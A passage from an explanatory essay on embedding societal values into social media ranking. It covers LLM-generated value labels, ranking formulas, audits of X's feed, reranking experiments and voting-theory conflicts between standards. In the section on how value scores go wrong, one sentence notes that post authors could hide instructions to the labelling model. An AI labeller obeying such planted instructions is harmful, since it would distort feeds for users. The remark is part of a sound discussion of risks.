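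*Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, by Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, describes a way to produce these labels. Designers choose a concept that social scientists already measure, turn the measure into instructions for an AI model, compare the model's labels with people's, and add the labels to the ranking. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) did this for one value in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*. They call the method a societal objective function. An objective function is the quantity a system tries to maximise.

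### From a value to a labelling guide

"Good for democracy" is too vague for a label because people could disagree about which posts qualify. Jia and colleagues chose the narrower aim of reducing anti-democratic attitudes because political scientists had recently measured these attitudes in a study of 32,059 people. The measure has eight parts: dislike of the opposing party, keeping one's distance from its supporters, distrust of people in general, opposition to cooperation between parties, biased judgment of political facts, and support for partisan violence, undemocratic practices and undemocratic candidates.

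Borrowing an existing measure saves work and lets critics see exactly what the company means by its standard. But the measure Jia and colleagues borrowed is a survey of people, which asks, for example, whether their party should accept the result of an election it loses. To apply it to posts, they rated each post by how far it would promote in its readers the attitude the survey measures. Those ratings are predictions about a post's effects, and the survey's success in measuring people's attitudes doesn't show that anyone can make such predictions accurately.

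The next step is to write a guide to what raters should look for. In this case, raters scored each post from 1 to 3 on each of the eight parts, so the total ran from 8 to 24. For dislike of the opposing party, they looked for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration, and gave a 2 for either and a 3 for both. The researchers added emotion and exaggeration themselves while writing the guide.

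For support for partisan violence, the guide has three factors. Here is how its rules apply to four invented posts:

| Post | Supports violence | Name-calling | Emotion or exaggeration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A soup recipe | No | No | No | 1 |
| "This tax bill will destroy us all!" | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| A furious call to attack the "vermin" in the other party | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Calm advice on how to beat up the other party's canvassers | Yes | No | No | None given |

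The rules have no score for the last post, though a sensible rater would presumably improvise one. They also treat the tax post as partly supporting violence, although it doesn't support violence. Both faults occur because the rules count an angry tone as part of the value.

### Comparing the model's labels with people's

Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts by hand. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The team then turned the guide into prompts for GPT-4, refined the wording on 205 of the posts, and tested the prompts on the other 200. GPT-4's total scores agreed well with the human scores (alpha of 0.78).

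On one of the eight parts, support for undemocratic practices, alpha was −0.09, no better than chance. The total doesn't reveal this. The human raters had given 99% of the test posts the lowest score, so a program that always answered 1 would have been right 99% of the time, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4. Jia and colleagues reply that this part varied so little that mistakes about it barely affected the order of the feed. That is true of these 200 posts, but a platform would need this label most when many posts were urging people to ignore an election result.

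Two people who write a guide together usually agree on how to apply it, but strangers agree much less. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) found this in *Whose Values?*, when they asked 1,079 Americans to rate posts from X. They based the ratings on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which tries to cover the motives that people in all societies recognise. Its 19 values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure, are arranged in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

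After some training, each participant rated 30 posts from 0 to 6 on these values. The average correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was 0.20. For example, one post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it thought it expressed equality and not tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. The average understates agreement because it leaves out pairs who agreed that a post expressed no values. Even so, there is often no single right label for a model to learn.

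At first, GPT-4o's labels had an average correlation of 0.165 with those of individual raters, lower than the raters' correlation with one another. Training it on the 600 posts that raters had agreed about most raised the correlation to 0.294. Adding each rater's answers to 25 calibration questions raised it to 0.334, so raters agreed with the personalised labels more than with one another.

Personalised labels make sense for a standard based on what users want. If Nadia, the nurse, asks for more caring posts, she means posts she would find caring. They make less sense for a public standard, because whether a post encourages violence shouldn't depend on who is reading it.

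Comparing a model's labels with the average human rating can also make the labels look better than they are. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's labels were 0.95 points from the average human rating, while individual raters were 1.07 points from the average of the others. But suppose three people rate a post's humility 0, 0 and 6. A model that answers 2, a rating none of them gave, matches the average exactly, while the three people are 3, 3 and 6 points away from the average of the other two.

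### Setting weights for 19 values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues use the labels to let people rank their own feeds by Schwartz's values. GPT-4o reads each post, including any images and links, and scores it from 0 to 6 on all 19 values. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). Then

score = Σ (weight × value label)

Suppose Nadia gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.25 and power −1, and leaves the rest at 0. A post thanking hospital porters, rated 5 for caring and 2 for achievement, scores 5 + 0.5 = 5.5. A manager's boast, rated 6 for achievement and 4 for power, scores 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. The formula uses engagement only to break ties, but all the posts came from X's "For You" feed, so X had already selected them partly for engagement.

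A post is labelled 0 for a value whether it is unrelated to the value or contradicts it, so a recipe and a post mocking people who recycle both get 0 for protecting nature. A user who wants more posts in favour of protecting nature therefore can't use that slider to rank the mocking post below the recipe. The labelling guide in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) avoids this by asking separately how far a text expresses a value and whether it supports or violates it.

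Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could see the effect of the weights. In the first study, 141 X users filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers ranked posts from each person's feed by one of that person's top values at a time, and showed the result beside X's ordering without saying which was which. Participants picked the feed with more of the value 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 89.7% for caring but no better than chance for avoiding upsetting others (47.1%).

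In the second study, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider later recognised their own feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved several. If people who couldn't tell guessed, and were right half the time, then those who moved several sliders could tell in only 23% of trials. The sliders evidently have an effect, but most people who moved several couldn't see what it was. Neither study tested whether people would choose these feeds over X's for everyday use or be better off with them.

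Sliders suit standards based on what users want for themselves. They would be a poor way to apply a standard like Jia and colleagues', because the people who most enjoy hating their opponents could turn it off. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limits on sliders, such as keeping how often each value appears in a user's feed within a certain range of what other users see.

### What X's ranking promotes

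The same kind of label can show which values an existing feed promotes. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. They used all the posts from accounts each person followed as a baseline, and measured which values made a post more likely to move from it into the "For You" feed.

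| Group of values | Examples | Amplification coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Security, tradition, obeying rules | 0.133 |
| Openness to change | Independence, novelty | 0.034 |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, equality, protecting nature | −0.054 |

A positive coefficient means that X amplified posts expressing those values, and a negative coefficient means that it demoted them. The audit then compared these results with participants' stated values. Posts from the accounts participants followed tended to match those stated values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values X amplified had a slight negative correlation with them, at −0.15.

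Participants' own behaviour may explain this. The table gives the average correlation between their stated values and the values in posts that X amplified or that they liked, reposted or replied to.

| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified by X | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. X's ranking gave replies far more weight than likes, so a Democrat who argues with posts she dislikes may be shown more of them and reply again, which reinforces the pattern. Epstein and colleagues say that this loop still needs a causal test. Their data on individual behaviour are limited to 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. A repeat of the audit again found negative alignment for Democrats (−0.199), but slightly positive alignment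 for Republicans (0.037).

"Misaligned" is a strong word for these results, because people can hold a value without wanting to read posts that express it. Someone who cares about others, for example, may use X to follow crime and politics. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' second study, when people could move all 19 sliders, the weights they chose had an average correlation of only 0.39 with their own values. The audit shows that X's ranking departs from people's stated values, which is a good reason to ask them whether they want it to.

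### How much should the value count?

Most companies would add a value to their existing score and keep the engagement predictions. The simplest way is

score = E + λV

where E is the post's predicted engagement, V is its value label, and λ (the Greek letter lambda) sets how much the value counts. Suppose V measures how much a post contributes to civil, informed discussion, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a feed has three posts. An outrage post has an E of 0.9 and a V of −0.6. A local news story has 0.5 and 0.5, and a friend's photo has 0.6 and 0.2.

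| λ | Outrage | Local news | Friend's photo | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Outrage, photo, news |
| 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.66 | Outrage, photo, news |
| 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.675 | 0.67 | Outrage, news, photo |
| 0.37 | 0.678 | 0.685 | 0.674 | News, outrage, photo |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 | News, photo, outrage |

The outrage post loses first place when 0.9 − 0.6λ = 0.5 + 0.5λ, which gives λ = 0.4 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.364. The order of the three posts doesn't change until λ reaches 0.333, and it has reversed by 0.375. A company that set λ = 0.3 could truthfully announce that it had "added civility to the ranking" even though these posts would still appear in the same order.

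As with the weight on replies, the company can't find the right λ by measuring the posts. At 0.5, it is willing to give up half a point of predicted engagement for one point of civility, and at 0.3, less. So choosing λ is a normative decision, even if an engineer makes it by trying a few values and keeping the one that looks best. The effect of λ also depends on the scale of V. If the label ran from −6 to 6 instead, the same λ would have six times the effect.

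Ranking by a normative standard may reduce engagement less than expected. Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), a short version of Bernstein and colleagues' argument, suggests that current feeds are so far from the best possible that modelling values directly could improve several outcomes at once. Jia and colleagues' experiments give this some support. In the first, 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans saw a mock site with 60 political posts. People whose feed put anti-democratic posts last rated the opposing party about 5 points warmer, on a 101-point scale, than people with an engagement-ranked feed, and spent no less time reading. A repeat with 558 people, in which GPT-4 labelled the posts, found a difference of 5.5 points.

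But a newest-first feed did about as well as the new ranking, and people who saw no feed were 8 points warmer than the engagement group. Support for undemocratic practices didn't change. The site showed only politics, and each person used it once. A later field experiment on partisan animosity reranked people's real X feeds, so it is a better guide to what such a ranking would do.

### Choosing the mix instead

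A company that uses E + λV sets a price for the value and accepts whatever mix of posts results. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, start from the mix. Their method, NAILS, lets a newspaper's editors say what share of recommendations each category should have across all readers. It then multiplies every article's predicted probability of a click by

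target share of the article's category ÷ category's current share

and rescales the results so that each reader's probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a newspaper has two readers, and its recommendations to them are currently 60% sport, 30% news and 10% opinion overall. The editors want 40%, 40% and 20%. Dividing each target share by the current share gives sport a factor of 0.67, news 1.33 and opinion 2.

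| | Sport | News | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 before | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Reader 1 after | 64% | 24% | 12% |
| Reader 2 before | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Reader 2 after | 23% | 51% | 26% |
| Both readers after | 43% | 38% | 19% |

The sports fan still gets mostly sport, and the total falls just short of the target. Kruse and colleagues accept this error in return for a method that needs no retraining. They also use a setting called λ, but theirs runs from 0 to 1 and blends the old probabilities with the new ones.

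A test of NAILS on records from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet* used the mix of articles that editors had made available as the editors' target. Across all readers, NAILS came closer to this mix than CaliRec, an older method that builds each reader's list to match a target, but CaliRec was much closer for individual readers. The average mismatch between a reader's top ten and the target (0 means identical) was 3.80 at the start, 3.42 with NAILS at its best and 0.50 with CaliRec. Using the editors' mix as the target slightly improved click predictions, while using equal shares for every category generally made them worse.

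The choice between CaliRec and NAILS depends on the standard. A participatory democrat who wants every citizen to see some politics should prefer CaliRec, because NAILS could meet its target by giving political news mainly to people who already read it. NAILS suits an editor who cares about the paper's overall emphasis but accepts that individual readers will see different mixes. With either method, a fixed share for local politics will promote weak stories in weeks with little local political news. E + λV has the opposite fault, since a week of highly engaging celebrity news could push local politics out altogether.

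### How value scores go wrong

The first check is whether a label measures the value or only the tone. Under a guide like Jia and colleagues', the evicted cleaner's furious post about her landlord might lose points for emotion and name-calling, while a polite proposal to take the vote away from tenants might lose hardly any. Jia and colleagues recognise that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice and recommend balancing several values, but this will help the cleaner only if another label detects what is good about her post. A company can test a label by writing a calm and an angry version of each of about a hundred claims. If the label's scores differ more between the two versions of a claim than between different claims, it is mostly measuring tone.

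Errors can also affect some groups more than others. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite reports from members of minority groups that platforms treated their posts as hate speech when they described racist language used against them. Jia and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, in which a model that handles a community's language poorly misses anti-democratic posts from that community. Suppose 95% of posts are in standard English and the model mislabels 4% of them, along with 30% of the rest, which are in a dialect. The overall error rate is 5.3%, which looks acceptable. But if the local news story in the example were in that dialect and the model gave it a V of 0.1 instead of 0.5, it would score 0.55 at λ = 0.5 and drop from first place to last.

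To find such errors, a company has to compare labels with human ratings separately for each dialect and group, and include raters who speak the dialect. The choice of other raters also matters. For 8 of the 19 values in *Whose Values?*, how strongly people held the value predicted whether they saw it in posts, and Republicans were more likely than others to see humility or concern for nature. Personalising the labels improved them more for Republicans and for men, which suggests the shared labels suited those groups less well.

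Once a label affects reach, creators have a reason to write posts that the label favors. Bernstein and colleagues point out that people or systems can exploit the gap that always exists between a value and its measure. If the author of the outrage post removes the insults but keeps the false accusation, V might rise from −0.6 to 0, and the post would return to the top at λ = 0.5 with a score of 0.90. An author could also hide instructions to the labelling model in the post. Neither Bernstein and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues measured how often such exploitation would happen.

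If creators respond to a civility label by being more civil, the policy is working. To check whether they are, a company can have people who can't see the labels rate a new random sample of posts every month. If the labels improve and the human ratings don't, creators are learning to satisfy the label without being more civil. The company should keep the human ratings out of the ranking and the model's training, or it will lose its only independent check.

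Average scores can hide conflicts between values. In the audit of X, the coefficient for all the values that concern other people or society was only 0.002, because X amplified security and tradition but demoted care and equality, and the effects nearly cancelled out. Values can also cancel out within one post. With Nadia's weights, a general's promise to protect his people by crushing their neighbours might get 6 for caring and 6 for power, for a total of 0, the same as a photo of someone's lunch. She would probably want to treat the two posts differently. A company will notice such cases only if it keeps the separate labels and looks at posts where large positive and negative terms cancel out.

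## Testing whether a ranking change does what the standard asks

A company with accurate value labels can use them to check whether its feed contains fewer insults after a ranking change. If the standard requires that users come to think better of one another, the company needs an experiment on real users, because the labels don't measure users' attitudes.

### What a good test needs

A platform should test a ranking change against a control group that keeps the old feed, with members chosen at random so that the groups differ systematically only in their feeds. Suppose it starts demoting hostile political posts two months before an election. It measures affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Among people with the new feed, the average gap between ratings of their own side and the other side grows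 from 40 degrees to 43. If the gap grows from 40 to 45 in the control group, the new ranking probably held it down by 2 degrees. Without a control group, the platform could wrongly conclude that the change increased polarization.

Researchers should also publicly register their outcomes in advance. Suppose a ranking change does nothing, and someone measures ten unrelated outcomes and counts as a success any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. The probability of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The outcomes should come from the standard. If the aim is to inform voters, researchers should test what voters know, and use engagement only to estimate what the change costs the company.

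The test has to last long enough for the novelty to wear off and for slow benefits to appear, as they did with Facebook's quality terms.

Effects can also pass between users. Suppose a new ranking would warm everyone's feelings towards the other party by 4 degrees if all users had it, with 2 degrees coming from their own calmer feeds and 2 from friends who had become calmer and wrote less hostile posts. If the platform tests the ranking on a random half of its users, everyone has about half as many calmer friends as they would after a full launch, so everyone gains 1 degree from their friends. The treated group gains 3 degrees in total and the control group gains 1, so the test shows an effect of 2 degrees instead of 4. A platform can reduce this error by assigning whole clusters of friends, or whole cities, to one ranking or the other.

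### Moving hostile posts up and down

Until recently, outsiders could hardly run such tests because only the platform could change the feed. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) avoided this limit by using a browser extension that reordered X's "For You" feed before it reached the screen. The researchers recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 presidential campaign.

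In the study described in an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a language model scored political posts on the eight antidemocratic attitudes that Jia and colleagues had used. The researchers targeted posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes, which made up about a tenth of participants' feeds. Participants used the ordinary feed for three days, then spent seven days in the treatment or control group.

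In one of two parallel experiments, with 727 people, the extension pushed the targeted posts far down the treated group's feeds, so they saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added about 11 such posts a day from each participant's own political side, which raised exposure by 23%. The table shows the effects on 100-point scales, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

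| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, while reading | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, while reading | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, while reading | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

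Calm and excitement didn't change. The effects on anger and sadness were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably short-lived. The researchers detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

Both intervals in the top row come close to zero, so neither result is very convincing alone. Together they are better evidence, because opposite changes to the feed moved feelings in opposite directions. Most participants (74%) said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so it is unlikely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

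The treatment lasted only a week, during an election campaign. It covered only the web version of X, and only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. The final survey came the day after treatment ended, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warmer feelings lasted.

The effect on engagement is also uncertain. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change and infer that any effect would be small. But when the extension demoted hostile posts, people liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. Chance could explain both differences in a sample this size. If they were real, a company would lose about a sixth of its likes and more than a third of its reposts.

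### Five algorithms on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X. It again used a browser extension. Each person got either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives. The researchers chose two of the alternatives themselves and selected the other three through a competition. The first two both used Perspective, a Google tool that labels text.

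- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as reasoning, compassion, curiosity and respect.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that went against political stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
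- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected average Republicans and average Democrats to find "valuable, interesting, and engaging".
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed, on topics like those the user already saw.

The polarization index combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. In the planned main analysis, which pooled all five algorithms, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations (standard error 0.012, 95% interval about −0.051 to −0.003).

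On average, people rated their own side about 40 degrees warmer than the other on the thermometer, and the new feeds cut that gap by 1.5 degrees. The average would fall by the same amount if one person in 27 stopped preferring their own side and nobody else changed. Assuming the gaps follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a new feed would have a smaller gap than a randomly chosen person with the old feed about 51 times in 100. Stray and colleagues describe the change as reversing two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States, which sounds larger only because the national trend is slow, at about 0.6 degrees a year. The thermometer result is not quite statistically significant by itself.

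The next table shows each algorithm's results. The first two columns of figures are in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets, and the others are in minutes a day. An asterisk means that chance would produce a result at least that large less than 5% of the time.

| Algorithm | Polarization | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
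| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (0.019) | −0.025 (0.019) | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 (0.017)* | −0.016 (0.019) | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (0.019) | −0.064 (0.017)* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (0.018) | −0.010 (0.018) | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044 (0.017)* | −0.068 (0.018)* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

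All five estimates for polarization are negative, but the differences between them are too small to show which algorithm works best. Diverse Approval, the algorithm most like bridging-based ranking, had the smallest estimated reduction. This is only weak evidence against bridging, because the algorithm relied on a model's predictions of what each party would approve of, which the researchers hadn't systematically checked.

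Reported experience covers whether people had made meaningful connections on the platforms, learned something useful, or seen things that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Across all five algorithms, it worsened by 0.038 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.012. The statistical evidence for this change is stronger than for the fall in polarization. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes, so a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005. The decline in reported experience meets that threshold, but the fall in polarization, with a p-value of roughly 0.02, does not.

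The pooled results showed no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, political knowledge, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much opponents support it. Short surveys in the feed also found no effect on negative emotions, though few people answered them. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

The researchers designed Add News mainly to increase knowledge, but it did not detectably do so. The knowledge test was crude, since participants only judged whether five headlines were true in each survey. Still, a company that adopted Add News to inform voters would have no evidence that it worked, even though Add News had the best result on polarization.

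### What the new feeds cost

For all five algorithms combined, the paper reports 0.32 more minutes a day on X, 0.37 fewer on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit. These figures are nearly identical to those in its supplement for the two Perspective algorithms alone. A simple average of the five estimates would be 0.13 more minutes on X, 0.29 fewer on Facebook and 0.12 fewer on Reddit. The figures for each algorithm are therefore safer to use.

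Stray and colleagues call the effects on engagement small and sometimes positive. The effects are small in minutes but larger as percentages, because the extension recorded only desktop use, which averaged under six minutes a day on Facebook and about three on X. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic algorithm cut time on Facebook by about 7% and raised it on X by about 16%, while Diverse Approval cut time on X by about 17%. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team says it doesn't know why the platforms differ. The title is fair for some algorithms on X, but Facebook would have more reason to hesitate before adopting them.

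The team expects that polarization would fall more if a platform adopted these algorithms, partly because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. People who become less polarized also tend to share less polarizing posts, and politicians and journalists might write differently if the ranking rewarded it. The point about phones is persuasive. Writers might become less polarizing, or they might only learn to satisfy the labels. An experiment with 9,386 people could not show which would happen, since no politician would change how they write for so small an audience.

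About 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, so the comparison is probably fair, but people willing to keep a research extension for months may not be typical users.

### Why earlier experiments found no effect

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta staff ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports one with 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, Facebook demoted all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the treated users' politics. Such content fell to 36% of their feeds, compared with 54% in the control group. The treated users saw less uncivil language, but the researchers found no measurable effect on affective polarization or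 seven other attitudes.

Another experiment, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), moved people to newest-first feeds. They saw more political and untrustworthy content, but less uncivil content on Facebook. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, neither this change nor showing people fewer reshared posts affected their political attitudes.

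These results conflict with the newer ones less than they seem to. In their Facebook experiment, Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The pooled effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was less than a quarter of that, so Nyhan and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size.

The experiments also targeted different content. Demoting like-minded sources affects a cousin's holiday photos as well as their political posts, and political posts made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, politics and social issues made up 32% of the average participant's feed, and the extension picked out the hostile posts.

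The effect may also depend on the platform. Among Challenge participants who hadn't been using X, polarization fell by an estimated 0.015 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.016. This estimate is compatible with no effect on Facebook and Reddit, but also with the same effect as in the full sample.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest another explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the ranked feed or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks. Switching from the newest-first feed to the ranked feed moved people's opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. Switching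 from the ranked feed to the newest-first feed had no comparable effect, even though that comparison included three times as many people.

People who switched to the ranked feed had begun following more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in a newest-first feed too. Turning the ranking off doesn't undo those follows, so the Meta experiments may have come too late to detect the algorithm's earlier effects. This explanation is uncertain because people had chosen their original feeds, and those who prefer newest-first may react differently to ranking. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but could not adjust for personality.

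Neither switch changed affective polarization. A company that tested X's algorithm only with a feeling thermometer would have missed its effect on political opinions. That effect matters if the company's standard forbids favouring one side. The researchers suggest in the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities. If so, a test lasting a few weeks would tend to detect changes in opinion but miss changes in identity.

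### Control groups that last a year

Platforms run thousands of experiments a year, many lasting only days or weeks. Moehring and colleagues, writing for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, want the law to require longer ones. Each year, a platform would freeze the service's design for a new group of users, called a holdout group, for at least 12 months. Everyone else would get changes as usual. Changes meant to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as suicide, could apply to both groups, provided they didn't increase engagement or revenue.

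The platform would compare how many people in each group were still active after one, six and 12 months, how they described their experiences, and how they scored on measures of harm and benefit such as well-being and conflict. It would publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them every year, because a company could make the current version look better by neglecting the frozen one, for instance by not retraining its models.

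This would make it harder for a company to defend a change that raises clicks in March but drives people away by December. But because the holdout group misses all the year's changes, a bad result wouldn't show which change caused it. To find out whether a civility term works, a company needs a separate long-running group that gets everything except that term.

A year-long holdout also compares this year's feed with last year's, and both may be bad. As the findings about X show, earlier rankings still affect existing users through the accounts they follow, so some of the control group should be new users who have never had the ranked feed. Even these users would read posts by people whom the ranking had influenced, so a long test does not remove effects that pass between users.

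### Is less hostility always better?

Even if a perfect experiment showed that a ranking permanently reduced affective polarization by 2 degrees, the company would still need a bridge premise to conclude that it ought to use that ranking.

The usual premise is that hostility between parties damages democracy. Stray and colleagues cite research linking this hostility to intolerance, distrust, difficulty in reaching compromises and sometimes violence. They acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence that hostility weakens support for democratic norms or leads to violence. Their own experiment does not support the premise, because polarization fell without any detectable fall in support for violence. Jia and colleagues likewise found no change in support for undemocratic practices. A company that wants less political violence should measure attitudes to violence directly rather than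 assume that warmer feelings between parties will change them.

Some hostility may also be warranted. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan argued in 2018 that anger can be apt, meaning a fitting response to a real injustice, even when it makes matters worse. Two voters, Ruth and Carl, might each rate the other party's supporters at 20 degrees, Ruth because many of her neighbours campaigned to close the only polling station in her part of town, and Carl because he believes a made-up quotation. A feed that raises both ratings to 22 gets the same credit for each, although Carl has come closer to the truth and Ruth may just have heard less about the polling station.

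A defender of depolarization can reply that the thermometers in both experiments asked about ordinary supporters of the other party, not its leaders, and few supporters have tried to stop anyone from voting. Challenging Stereotypes also cites evidence that people overestimate how extreme their opponents are. If so, much hostility is undeserved, and reducing the average will often be an improvement. This is a strong reply to someone who thinks the present level of hostility is about right, but it doesn't help Ruth, who has good reasons for her hostility.

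A better premise might be that a feed should not make people more hostile than the facts justify. A test of that premise would measure whether people's beliefs about their opponents became more accurate, as well as whether their feelings became warmer. The closest outcome measured in the Challenge was how much people thought their opponents supported violence. The Challenging Stereotypes algorithm, which was meant to correct exaggerated beliefs, raised this estimate by 0.072 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.037. The increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the algorithm corrected this belief.

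The labels raise the same problem. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that people whose feeds had a higher proportion of posts opposing cooperation between the parties felt colder towards the other side afterwards. But "Don't compromise with them on the voting bill" is an ordinary political position, and sometimes the right one. A company that adjusted its labels to make people rate the other side as warmly as possible could end up hiding posts like this.

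A smaller gap also doesn't always mean that people think better of their opponents. In the Challenge, about half of the estimated change came from people cooling towards their own party, though neither half was significant on its own. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it, but their index would also fall if people stopped caring about politics. The short surveys in the feed found no significant drop in political interest, but too few people answered to rule one out.

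A company should register its moral premises before the test, along with the outcomes it plans to measure. It should state whose hostility it wants to reduce, on what grounds, and how much it would let users' experience worsen to achieve this. If it waits for the results, it can choose whichever principle makes them look like a success.

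## Who may set the standard and how conflicts are settled

A company that writes down its moral premises may find that they conflict. Suppose it accepts one standard based on what is good for users, another on public discussion and a third on fairness to speakers. It has one open slot at the top of the feed in Omar's city, where the vote on the rent cap is approaching. It could show a comedy sketch by a little-known performer, a guide to the vote from the city's biggest newspaper, or the evicted cleaner's post about her landlord.

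| Standard | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good for the user | Sketch | Guide | Cleaner |
| Public discussion | Guide | Cleaner | Sketch |
| Fairness to speakers | Cleaner | Sketch | Guide |

The newspaper comes last on fairness because it already reaches most of the city.

The company might treat each standard as a voter and let the majority decide. The sketch then beats the guide by two to one, the guide beats the cleaner's post by two to one, and the cleaner's post beats the sketch by two to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They give power to whoever sets the order of the votes, because the item left out of the first vote always wins the second. For example, if the company compares the sketch with the guide first and puts the winner against the cleaner's post, the cleaner's post wins.

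Other voting rules have related problems. A company might want a rule that always puts three or more items in a consistent order, whatever the standards' rankings, follows the standards when they all agree, and compares any two items only by how each standard orders those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any rule meeting these conditions must let one standard decide every comparison. A company therefore has to give one standard priority or relax a condition, for example by considering how much better one item is than another.

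### Weights, priority and minimums

Suppose the company scores each item from 0 to 10 on each standard and adds up the scores.

| Item | User | Public | Fairness | Equal weights | User counts double | Fairness counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 10 | 2 | 5 | 17 | 27 | 22 |
| Guide | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18 | 25 | 20 |
| Cleaner | 2 | 6 | 9 | 17 | 19 | 26 |

Weights always produce an order, and they let a large gain on one standard outweigh a small loss on another. But each item ranks first under one of these three sets of weights, and there is no natural way to decide how many points of enjoyment equal a point of fairness. Enough enjoyment can also outweigh a serious harm, as in the case of the doctor's home address.

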